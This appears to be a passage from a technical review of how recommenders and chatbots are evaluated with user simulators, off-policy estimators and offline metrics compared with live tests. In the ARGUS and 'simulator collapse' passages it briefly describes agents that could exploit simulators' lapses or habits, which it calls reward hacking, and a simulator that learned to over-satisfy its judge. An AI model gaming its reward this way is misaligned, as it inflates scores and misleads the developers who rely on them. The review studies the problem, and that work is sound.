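A simulator fitted to logged data can be wrong about sequences of recommendations that the log doesn't contain. Suppose a video app has never shown more than two cooking clips in a row. A simulator fitted to its log learns that people who have just watched a cooking clip watch another 60% of the time, but the log has no examples of people getting bored. If a learner tries twenty cooking clips in a row, the simulator predicts 12 views, while real people might leave after five clips. Testing the simulator on sessions held back from the log would not expose the mistake, because those sessions have no long runs of cooking clips either. Errors can also build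 up, because the simulator predicts each response partly from the ones it has already simulated.

Language models may have learned from their general training that people get bored, but the 2026 studies did not test them on long sessions under unfamiliar policies. A more direct check is to fit a simulator to data from before a new policy and test it on data from afterwards. NetEase's dataset allows this because it has separate logs from before and after the company introduced reinforcement learning.

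Hsu and colleagues attribute their success to varied training data and to a new policy that was not radically different from the old one. They suggest measuring how far a policy departs from those in the training data before trusting a simulated result. They also point out that developers are more likely to discover that a simulator has overrated a policy than that it has underrated a good one. They will try the overrated policy on real users, but will probably discard the underrated one and never learn of the mistake unless they sometimes run live tests of policies that did badly in simulation.

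## Do simulated conversation partners prepare a system for real people?

Developers use simulated conversation partners to test chatbots and, increasingly, to train them. These partners have to write, whereas a simulated reader of a news feed only has to click, skip or leave. Their use raises the questions of whether they behave like people and whether a chatbot trained with them serves people better.

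### How a simulated user produces a turn

The oldest simulated users follow rules written by a designer, who also gives each one a goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant in the north of the city and getting its phone number. If the system asks about price, the simulated user replies with the dialogue act "inform: cheap", which a template can turn into a sentence. Researchers later trained simulators on recorded dialogues, and now mostly instruct a general language model to play the user, according to *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026).

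Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) print a typical prompt for a role-playing simulator of this kind in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. It contains an instruction to act as a human user, a summary of what the user wants, the conversation so far, and guidelines such as making vague requests at first and occasionally making mistakes. At each turn, the model summarises the assistant's latest answer, writes a thought about what to say next, and then writes the user's message. When the user's goal seems to have been met, the model writes a stop signal instead.

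Designers can give the model that plays the user a description of a particular person. Hong and colleagues derive theirs from seven facts about real users of a Chinese assistant, including age group, region and how often they like or dislike replies. But the model may not stick to its description. According to *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, general language models often contradict their earlier statements or drop the role. Training them for consistency reduced these lapses by more than 55%.

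A fine-tuned simulator learns to write the user's side of a conversation from transcripts of people talking to chatbots. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Each example starts with a short summary of the user's goal. The model receives the whole conversation but learns to predict only the user's words and a marker for the end of the conversation. In use, the simulator starts from a real person's first message and writes the user's later messages.

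Training reduced the simulator's perplexity on unseen conversations from 7.4 to 4.2. This means the model was about as uncertain about each piece of a word as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options before training, and among four afterwards.

The two kinds of simulator can pose very different problems for an assistant. In an example from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a role-playing model states a coding problem clearly and directly. A fine-tuned model brings up the same problem in the roundabout way real users often do, and the assistant fails to solve it. Across many coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o, then a strong assistant, succeeded 74.6% of the time with role-playing simulators and 57.4% of the time with fine-tuned ones. The lower rate doesn't prove that the fine-tuned simulators are more realistic, since a simulator that wrote nonsense would also lower it. To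 judge realism, researchers have to compare simulated users with people.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with τ-bench (tau-bench), a common test for customer-service agents. The agent has to change flight bookings or process returns by looking up and editing records, and it earns a reward if the final records are correct. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues instead had 451 people act out 165 tasks with the same agent and then rate the conversations. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how closely people resemble one another.

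They scored 31 simulators on six measures: communication style, how much information they gave at a time, how they sought clarification, how they reacted to errors, how closely their ratings matched people's, and whether the agent succeeded about as often with them as with people. The behaviour scores compare how often people and simulators do something, by dividing twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two. If 20% of people complained after an error and only 5% of simulated customers did, the score would be 2 × 5/(20 + 5) = 40%.

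The groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 overall, and the best simulator, the general model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The gap was widest on communication style, where people scored 87.4 and the best of the 16 simulators in the main results scored 60.8. Simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to each other, and they gave complete information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people would push back. They also rated the agent generously, with GPT-5.1 overestimating how human it seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

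The people in this study were also acting, with no flights of their own at stake. Customers with real problems might be angrier, vaguer or more persistent, so the true gap could be larger. The behaviour scores also compare averages, which can hide the differences between customers that a personalised system has to learn. A simulator could score perfectly even if all its customers complained equally often, while some real customers complain constantly and others never do.

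Fine-tuning did not help on τ-bench. The four models fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and the one from *Flipping the Dialogue* scored 62.0. Suh and colleagues give likely reasons when they discuss their own, similar simulator. They trained it on open-ended chats, in which people behave differently than they do with customer service, and it never had to follow the long instructions that τ-bench gives its simulated customers. A fine-tuned simulator may therefore be realistic only in the kind of conversation it was trained on.

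Cooperative simulated customers make an agent look better than it is. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that an agent using GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users. The rate rose to 82.4–84.4% when three leading general models simulated the customers. Two small general models made the task too hard, and the rate fell to about 48%. Models trained to simulate users came closer, with success rates within 10.3 percentage points of the real-user result.

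The error depends on the task, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting 20 points. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's shopping tasks. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success with real people on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer, which could easily reverse the ranking of two similar agents.

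The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the difference was larger among older speakers. Simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A company that tests only on simulated customers could therefore miss that its agent serves some people worse than others.

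### How do simulated users react to an unfamiliar system?

As a chatbot trains, it may start to behave in ways that its simulated partner's data don't cover, a problem that also affects simulators of recommender users. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a test of this at Google. The team collected over 4,000 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. The team randomly assigned some participants, without telling them, to a bad chatbot that misread requests and searched poorly. Participants later reported how satisfied and frustrated they had felt at each turn.

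The team then fine-tuned a simulator only on conversations with the good chatbot and had it talk to the bad one. The simulated shoppers became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people had. A general model given examples of similar human conversations before each turn also adapted, but a role-playing simulator given only instructions remained unnaturally polite and patient.

This is encouraging, but the bad chatbot was obviously different from the good one. A system trained in simulation may find odder behaviour, such as flattery that works on the simulator but annoys people.

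A classifier trained to tell the simulated conversations from human ones still recognised nearly all of them, including those from the fine-tuned simulator, whose grammar was flawless and whose turn-taking was too regular. People find single messages harder to judge. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to imitate particular people by rewarding replies that a language-model judge could mistake for the real person's. They then showed 360 participants someone's earlier messages and two candidate replies, one real and one simulated. Participants took the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time in chats and 50% in Reddit discussions.

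A perfect imitation would score 50%, so 57% is no better. It may mean that the simulator had learned what people expect a user to sound like. This effect was stronger in early experiments, where the simulator learned to write replies that its judge rated as more human than the human's, and the team capped the reward to discourage it. The test also covered only one reply at a time, and a simulator can write plausible replies but still give in too easily over a whole conversation.

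### What happens when an assistant trains on them?

An unrealistic simulated user could still teach an assistant something useful. Suh and colleagues tested this directly by training assistants on different simulators and having people judge the results. They trained copies of one small language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, using GRPO and a different simulator for each copy. During training, two other language models scored every finished conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant had served the user's goal. The scoring models had access to that goal, but the assistant did not. The scoring models and rules were the same for every copy, and each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

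The four simulators in the main comparison all used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- **Plain role-play:** the model follows the prompt described above and writes all of the user's messages.
- **Role-play with a real opening:** the first message comes from a real user, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** the opening is real, and the model receives a randomly chosen manner for each conversation, such as being impatient, typing carelessly or asking side questions.
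- **Fine-tuned:** the opening is real, and a version of the model trained on WildChat writes the rest.

In the test with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued the conversation from it. The test included three assistants: the untrained one, the one trained on plain role-play and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator. A tie counts as half a win.

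| Comparison | Wins for the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator, against trained on plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

After 100,000 conversations with a role-playing partner, the assistant was no more popular with people than it had been at the start. Participants liked its complete drafts and tidy structure but often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. They described the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of the context, though some found its responses too long or too literary when they wanted something brief.

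The comparison in the last row mixes two differences. The fine-tuned simulator started from real opening messages, while plain role-play invented its own, and the researchers did not test the other two role-play versions on people. For those, the evidence comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant has to write the next reply. Language models, different from the judges used in training, check each reply against a list of about eleven requirements. These are the results:

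| Assistant trained on | Wins against untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No simulator (untrained) | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Starting from real messages explains part of the improvement, but the fine-tuned simulator still beat both versions that did so, winning 60.0% and 58.5% of direct comparisons. The test may have favoured it somewhat because WildBench's conversations also come from WildChat, although the simulator was not trained on those particular conversations.

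The choice of writing tasks probably favoured it as well. On WildBench, its lead over plain role-play was largest in creative writing, at 13 percentage points, with no clear difference in maths or coding. Tasks with a correct answer depend more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. The 58.1% is therefore likely to be near the highest result it would get in a test with people across all kinds of request.

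Suh and colleagues also did only one training run for each combination of simulator and assistant size. Reinforcement learning results can vary between runs, but the intervals in the first table reflect only the variation among participants' choices. The assistants were small by 2026 standards, worked only in English, and trained on conversations with at most five user messages. A much stronger assistant might already handle vague requests and gain less from the training. The assistants received no user traits, and the experiment measured whether people preferred an assistant in general, not whether it adapted to each person.

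Some evidence is more favourable to simulated users that only play a role. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a framework that trains agents on simulated users in tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. A mid-sized model trained this way outperformed several companies' proprietary models, and tests with people confirmed the result. This is compatible with the findings of Suh and colleagues, who measured how much an assistant improved on its own starting point, and UserRL covers tasks with clearer goals than creative writing.

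### Do personas and larger models close the gap?

Personas are the easiest way to make role-play more varied. Suh and colleagues took theirs from Shim et al. (2026), who found in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* that strong agents do much worse with uncooperative customers, even when those customers eventually supply all the information the agent needs. On WildBench, the assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained on real openings alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

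Better personas might make simulated training more useful. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used an automated search to find descriptions that produce realistic and varied customers. People who did not know which customers were simulated rated these as human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as ordinary simulated ones. Agents that trained with them succeeded 17% more often when they faced unfamiliar, difficult behaviour. Hand-written descriptions can produce caricatures. Phan and colleagues cite evidence that models exaggerate the behaviour they are told to show, so "be impatient" may produce a customer more impatient than almost any real one.

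A larger model did not make role-play more useful either. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona simulator with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistants' win rates against the untrained one were 60.0% and 63.3%, close to the original 61.3%. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate rose with size, from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion.

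This is probably because a better general model writes more fluently and helpfully, which doesn't make it more like a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* found that better assistants make worse simulators. Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and its realism, except within OpenAI's GPT series. A larger fine-tuned model, by contrast, has more capacity to imitate the variety in its human data.

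### Testing with a different simulator

Developers often test an assistant with the same simulator they used to train it. Suh and colleagues instead tested every assistant with every training simulator, plus a second fine-tuned simulator that wasn't used to train any of them. This one was fine-tuned on WildChat conversations with newer chatbots. The table below shows the training judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with one row for each simulator used in testing.

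| Tested with | Untrained | Trained on plain role-play | Trained on real openings | Trained on personas | Trained on fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

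The assistants trained on plain role-play and on the fine-tuned simulator look equally good when tested with plain role-play (the top row), but they are almost ten points apart when tested with either fine-tuned simulator. Testing only with plain role-play would have missed this difference. Personas made no clear difference on WildBench but raised scores by about two points with both fine-tuned simulators.

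Suh and colleagues also found that the gap between the assistant trained on real openings and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator grew during conversations with a fine-tuned partner. Both assistants' scores fell as the conversation went on, but the score of the one trained on real openings fell faster. Its training had included few follow-up messages like that partner's, and each poor reply led it further into conversations it had not been trained to handle. With a role-playing partner, the gap stayed about the same from turn to turn.

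Testing with a second simulator is much cheaper than recruiting hundreds of people, and here it correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer. It was less accurate about how much they improved. The assistant trained on plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant with both fine-tuned simulators, but people saw no difference between the two assistants, possibly because the simulated tests were scored by the same judges that had supplied the reward. The assistant may have learned to produce responses that those judges score highly, which would raise its score with any simulated partner.

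### How a learner comes to depend on one partner

In the terms of a Markov decision process, the user supplies the transition rule, and a role-playing simulator makes that rule unusually predictable.

Suppose an assistant can either ask a clarifying question or write a draft immediately, and a draft is worth 0.6. The question is worth 0.9 if the user answers it properly and 0.3 if they ignore it. A cooperative simulator answers 95% of the time, which makes the question worth 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87, so the assistant learns always to ask. That is the best policy for the simulator, but if real people answer only 40% of the time, the question is worth 0.54 and the assistant should write the draft instead.

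A simulator can also make success too easy by breaking its behaviour rules. *ARGUS* (2026) found that standard simulated customers broke these rules in 48–61% of conversations in which the agent completed its task, for example by revealing key information too early or giving in whenever the agent struggled. A simulator that follows an explicit agenda reduced this to 34%. An agent trained only to complete tasks could learn to provoke these lapses, which would be a form of reward hacking.

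Yu, Tomlin and colleagues call the dependence on one partner "simulator collapse" in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (2026). A general language model tends to produce the most typical response even when many others are plausible. If every simulated user responds this way, a learner can score highly with a narrow set of tactics that exploit those responses, and training does not encourage it to keep any others. Those tactics work poorly on other simulators and on people.

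Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first asks the simulating model to write out a range of possible responses with probabilities and then draws one of them, so that less typical responses occur too. The second trains the assistant against several simulators that also keep learning, so that it gains little from exploiting any one simulator's habits. They tested both on persuading people to donate to charity, on a newer version of τ-bench and on a test of collaboration. Compared with training on a single fixed simulator, the first remedy raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% and the second by up to 14%. Their study with real users showed similar gains.

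Yu and colleagues emphasise variety, whereas Suh and colleagues emphasise learning from human data. The two overlap, because a simulator that imitates thousands of different users is also more varied. Suh and colleagues draw on research on cooperative games to describe a weakness of variety without human data: programs that train together can develop private conventions that fail with people. In the game Overcooked, training a program with an imitation of human players made it better at working with real ones. The gains in Yu and colleagues' human study suggest that private conventions did not cancel out the benefit in their tasks, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same people.

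### Simulators built for training

Phan and colleagues at Meta trained MIMESIS, a user simulator, both to imitate people and to vary its behaviour. Like other fine-tuned simulators, it first learns to write the user's side of real conversations. It then learns to write a private thought before each message, using a dataset in which people explained why they had sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for showing 13 kinds of behaviour at suitable moments, such as withholding a criterion the user cares about, gradually changing the request or not answering clarifying questions.

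Phan and colleagues then used the same algorithm to train one agent on MIMESIS and another on GPT-5.5 playing the user. They tested both in eight environments with nine simulators that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained on MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with all nine, and averaged 29.5 against the other agent's 26.1. A further method turned the simulator's private thoughts and next messages into written advice about each of the agent's replies. The agent used this advice only during training, and its average rose to 31.1.

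None of these tests of the trained agents involved people. Five of the nine test simulators were general models playing a role, like those that made τ-bench about 20 points too easy. The other four were released simulators that scored below MIMESIS on a broad test of simulation ability. The consistent advantage is a good sign, since the assistant that people preferred in Suh and colleagues' experiment had also done better in a similar test. But in the same experiment, the assistant trained on plain role-play also did much better with unfamiliar simulators than it had before training, and people did not notice the improvement.

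Another paper from October 2026, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trains a small assistant on a simulator that rates its own satisfaction after each reply, and compares it on WildBench with assistants trained on role-playing and fine-tuned simulators. WildBench uses real users' messages, but the assistant writes only one reply in each conversation, and the user never responds to it. According to Meshi and Goldman, how realistic a simulated user has to be for training to help is an open question. They propose training recommenders from scratch on realistic simulators and measuring the recommenders' real-world performance.

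## Can logged data predict how a new policy will perform?

Developers can also test a policy on logged data. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a finding that over 70% of published recommender studies rely on such offline tests. Deffayet (2024), in *Taming the Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, points out that the recommendations themselves can make the logged data out of date, for example by boring people.

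### Next-item prediction and its critics

The usual offline test is next-item prediction. Suppose a listener played songs A, B and C in that order. The tester gives the recommender A and B, has it rank the whole catalogue, and counts a hit if C is among the top 20. The hit rate is the share of tests that produce a hit.

In *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2022) counted how often researchers use next-item prediction. They found 55 papers on reinforcement learning for recommendation at nine major conferences between January 2017 and October 2022. Of these, 39 were about recommending items in sequence. Fifteen of the 39 relied on live tests or simulators, and the other 24 included an offline test. Next-item prediction was used in 22 of those 24, but the count doesn't show how many relied on it alone.

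Deffayet and colleagues have three objections to the test. The first is that it ignores the longer-term effects of recommendations. The recorded sequence is fixed, so a recommendation can't affect what the user does next, and a policy gets no credit for keeping someone watching for two more clips. They cite experiments in which learners that considered only immediate reward scored at least as well as sequential learners. Using a delayed reward, such as how long someone spent on an article, doesn't solve the problem, because the test still leaves out how one recommendation affects responses to later ones.

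The second objection is that the test favours recommenders that copy the old system. The item it counts as correct is the one the user chose from what that system offered. In the earlier video app example, 90% of sessions opened with a sensational clip. A recommender would score best by ranking sensational clips first, even though modest clips keep people watching longer.

Third, the test can hide overestimated items. A hit requires only that song C is in the top 20, but an app that plays one song will play the one ranked first. That could be an obscure song whose value the learner has badly overestimated, as offline learners tend to do, and the hit rate would hardly change. A larger catalogue is more likely to contain such a song.

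### Why does reinforcement learning still score well?

Many papers report that reinforcement learning improves next-item prediction, but if these objections are right, there is no obvious reason why it should. In *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation*, Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte (2024) looked for the cause of these gains. They first proved that the policy with the highest long-run reward can never predict the next item better than the best possible next-item predictor, and can do arbitrarily worse. The reported gains must therefore come from something other than finding a better long-run policy.

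One method gives a single neural network two outputs. The first predicts the next item, and the second uses Q-learning to estimate long-run value, with a reward of 5 for a purchase and 1 for a click. The recommendations come only from the first output, so Q-learning can affect them only by changing what the shared part of the network learns.

Labarca and colleagues then replaced Q-learning with simpler tasks, such as estimating the value of what users actually did next, without looking for a better action, or predicting how many items the user had already interacted with in the session. The table shows the percentage of purchases in which the item was among the top five recommendations, on data from the online shop RetailRocket. Adding an item to the basket counted as a purchase.

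| Network | Next-item prediction only | With Q-learning | With value of recorded behaviour | With count of past items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 16.0 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| NextItNet | 22.8 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 30.0 |
| Caser | 16.8 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| SASRec | 24.6 | 30.1 | 29.6 | 29.6 |

Most of the gain remained when the network was no longer trained to find a better policy, and for two of the networks, counting past items worked better than Q-learning. Of five factors tested as explanations for the values that Q-learning produced, the number of past items mattered most and the return that users actually generated mattered least. The second task seems to help because it makes the network retain more information about the session so far.

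This supports the critique. A high score shows that the network predicts choices well, but doesn't show whether it has learned to plan ahead. Labarca and colleagues studied only one family of methods on two shopping datasets, so other methods may score higher for other reasons. Their proof, however, applies to any method that gives weight to future rewards.

### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how much reward the new policy would have earned, which is more useful to know. Its basic method is inverse propensity scoring, the weighted average from the video app example. The "propensity" is the old system's probability of showing an item.

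Suppose an old system showed item X 80% of the time and item Y 20% of the time, and a new policy would reverse these shares. The log contains ten views:

| Item | Views | Clicks | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The estimate for the new policy is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 4)/10 = 0.45 clicks per view, compared with 0.3 for the old one. But if the other view of Y had also led to a click, the estimate would have been 0.85.

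A larger log makes the estimate more stable, but a policy that acts over many steps needs a very large one. Over ten steps, a weight can reach 4¹⁰, or about a million. The new policy would show Y ten times in a row in 11% of sessions, compared with about one session in ten million under the old system. A log of a million sessions would probably contain no such session, so the estimate would leave out that part of the new policy's behaviour.

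### Caps and reward models

One remedy is to cap the weights, as YouTube did. With a cap of 2, the first estimate in the example becomes (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 2)/10 = 0.25. The cap reduces the effect of an extra click on Y from 0.4 to 0.2, but it also makes the new policy look worse than the old one, even though the new policy favours the item with the higher click rate. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) explains that the estimate is unbiased only without a cap, but that a propensity close to zero then produces an extremely large weight.

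Estimates also vary with how often the old system happened to show each item. Suppose Y appeared 24 times in a log of 100 views instead of the expected 20, and X got clicks on exactly 25% of its views and Y on 50%. The true value of the new policy is 0.45, but the plain estimate is 0.53. A self-normalised estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights (115) instead of the number of views (100), gives 0.46.

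Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts rewards. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the formula:

V = average of [r̂(new policy) + w × (r − r̂(item shown))]

Here r̂ is the model's prediction, r is the recorded reward and w is the importance weight. The first term is the model's predicted reward under the new policy. The second term corrects that prediction using the model's error on the item the old system showed.

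Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 30% for X and 40% for Y. Its uncorrected estimate for the new policy is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.38, which is too low. In the log of 100 views, X got 19 clicks where the model predicted 22.8, and Y got 12 where it predicted 9.6. The weighted errors add up to 0.25 × (−3.8) + 4 × 2.4 = 8.65, or about 0.09 per view. Adding this to 0.38 gives a doubly robust estimate of 0.47.

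The method is "doubly" robust because the estimate is correct on average if either the model or the old probabilities are correct. The analysis by Dudík and colleagues assumes the model was fitted to separate data, which developers can get by splitting the log. In practice, the model and the probabilities are often both somewhat wrong. The method also doesn't remove the noise in the clicks. In the log of ten views, one more click on Y would still raise the estimate by 0.4.

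### Hidden causes and repeated luck

These methods assume that the old system's choices depended only on information in the log. Hidden confounding occurs when something missing from the log affects both what the system shows and how people respond.

Suppose half of an app's visitors are eager and click on anything 60% of the time, while the other half are in a hurry and click 10% of the time. X and Y are equally appealing. The old system used a signal that is missing from the log, and it showed Y to 35% of eager visitors and 5% of hurried ones, or 20% overall. Y's recorded click rate is then about 54% and X's about 30%, although either would get 35% if everyone saw it. An analyst who uses the overall shares of 80% and 20% as propensities would estimate 49% for the new policy instead of 35%, and a larger log would not correct the error.

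The system can solve this by recording the probability it used for each choice. Weights calculated from the actual probabilities, 35% and 5%, remove the error even if nobody recorded which visitors were eager.

Another mistake is to train and test a policy with the same weights. Suppose both views of Y in the small log led to clicks. Always showing Y then looks like the best policy, because each of those clicks gets a weight of 5 and the estimate is (2 × 5)/10 = 1, or a click on every view. A learner trained on this log would choose that policy, and testing it on the same log would give the same perfect score. Deffayet and colleagues warn that a policy-gradient recommender trained and tested this way looks optimal however badly it really performs.

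Testing on a separate log removes the effect of chance clicks, but not the error from propensities that are wrong in the same way in both logs. Deffayet and colleagues suggest that combining several estimators might help, though they consider the problem unsolved. They also propose measuring how much of a new policy's behaviour the log covers. A policy that does well within the covered part and rarely leaves it is safer to deploy than one whose high estimate depends on actions the old system hardly ever took.

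### Do ranking scores predict what users want?

In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked 45 recommendation models, with variations in training, to compare ordinary log tests with tests on much more complete records of what people liked. The fuller film records came from 51 MovieLens users who judged films that several algorithms had recommended. The fuller short-video records covered 1,411 Kuaishou users' responses to nearly all of 3,327 videos.

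Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When the aim was to put films that people were very interested in among the top ten, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29, depending on the design of the log test. At 0.29, the two tests agree on which of two models is better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the video data, every design gave a negative τ, between −0.17 and −0.59. At −0.5, the log test ranks the worse model higher three times out of four.

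The video result may be unusually bad because the data were not in time order, so the researchers had to split them at random, and because some models treated the share of a video watched as if it were a rating. One of the top three models on the fuller video records gives everyone the same ranking, so a model may score well there mainly by finding videos that almost anyone would watch twice. The fuller records are also not a live test, since nobody used the recommenders being compared.

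Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) reported more encouraging results from an earlier simulation study, *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* They tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Those with better offline scores generally got higher ratings from simulated users, although improving offline scores beyond a certain point raised ratings little. The offline data were a random sample of users and items, without the bias that an old recommender introduces, which probably made the offline scores more reliable than usual.

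In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) looked for offline measures that predict live results at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one model that can weight clicks more or less heavily relative to orders. They then randomly assigned users to five groups, each with a different weighting, and collected about 26.5 million impressions over two weeks in 2024.

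When the hit rate for the top 20 rose by 1%, the click rate rose by 0.9%, but the share of clicks that led to a purchase fell by 0.2%. To predict purchases after a click, Wilm and Normann devised "order density", which takes the clicked items that the model had ranked in the top 20 and measures the share that users went on to order. Multiplying the hit rate by the order density predicted the number of units sold.

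These results show that different offline measures predict different outcomes. Although the experiment included millions of impressions, it had only five sets of offline scores, all from the same model. It did not test whether the relationships hold for a different algorithm or for a policy designed to affect users' later behaviour.

*Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) reports similar success at a delivery company, where better offline ranking scores for two earlier recommenders had consistently led to better live results. The first version of the system that replaced them also improved both offline scores and live results, raising first-time orders from a store by 5.5% and the overall conversion rate by 0.16%. Offline scores may predict live results better at companies like these because the companies are comparing successive versions of similar systems. Parajuli and colleagues compared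 very different kinds of model, which is closer to the situation of a reinforcement learner that departs from the old system.

Companies often use offline tests as a filter. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes using inexpensive estimates to eliminate most candidate policies and a live experiment to choose among the rest. A filter based on next-item prediction will tend to eliminate the policies that differ most from the old one before they are tested on users. For chatbots, the filter can be a reward model that predicts users' reactions, such as Meta's, which the next section covers.

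Off-policy methods can also improve live experiments. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) shows that an A/B test can give more precise results by accounting for how similar the two policies are, because any difference in how people respond is due to chance when both policies would make the same choice.

### Do weighted estimates match A/B tests?

Estimates that account for how likely the old system was to choose each action have a better record, at least for simple decisions. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to look for shopping content when a user opens an image. For a small share of requests, Pinterest made this decision at random, with equal probability. The team estimated a new policy's effect using only the requests where the random decision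 matched the one the policy would have made.

At the strictest of six settings, the team predicted that the system would look for shopping content 78.5% less often (the live figure was 77.4%) and that impressions would fall by 18.1% (19.3% live). The accuracy of the first prediction is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the policy's own decisions and hardly at all on how people respond. The estimates for clicks were noisier but still in the right direction. The team recommends treating estimates of whole-session outcomes mainly as a guide to the trend.

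In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much engagement Netflix would lose without a particular row of titles on its homepage. They multiplied the gain from having the row available by the probability that it was available. The data came from a system that explored and recorded its probabilities. The team used self-normalised weights and raised any probability below 0.0001 to that value.

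The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the effects measured by 11 A/B tests that removed rows. This is strong agreement, but there were few tests, and removing rows is a smaller change than introducing a new policy for the whole page. Guo and colleagues tried several estimators before choosing this one. If they used the same 11 tests to choose it, the agreement may be weaker on new tests.

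Whole pages are harder to evaluate because a log rarely contains the exact page a new policy would show. Many services arrange recommendations in carousels, which are rows that users can swipe sideways. Ten rows can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, even before the system chooses the films in each row. Researchers therefore usually assume that people read a page in a certain way, such as from top to bottom, so that they can weight its parts separately.

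Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, reports eye-tracking evidence against four such assumptions. 87 people chose films from pages with ten rows of 15. They focused on both top corners of the first screen, not mainly on the top left as people do with search results. They usually looked at a row's films before its title, and often never looked at the title.

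Even among films that people had looked at, the chance of a click depended on the row, although the rows were in random order. Correcting for whether someone saw a film is therefore not enough to make clicks a measure of the film's appeal to them. The participants were completing set tasks, so people relaxing at home may browse differently. Kang plans to develop off-policy evaluation for carousels, either by reducing the page to a single list of the films a user probably considered or by treating it as a list of lists.

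## What happened when these systems were tested on live users?

A live test measures how real users respond to a new policy, but usually over a short period and using metrics the company wants to increase.

### A bookshop and a news page

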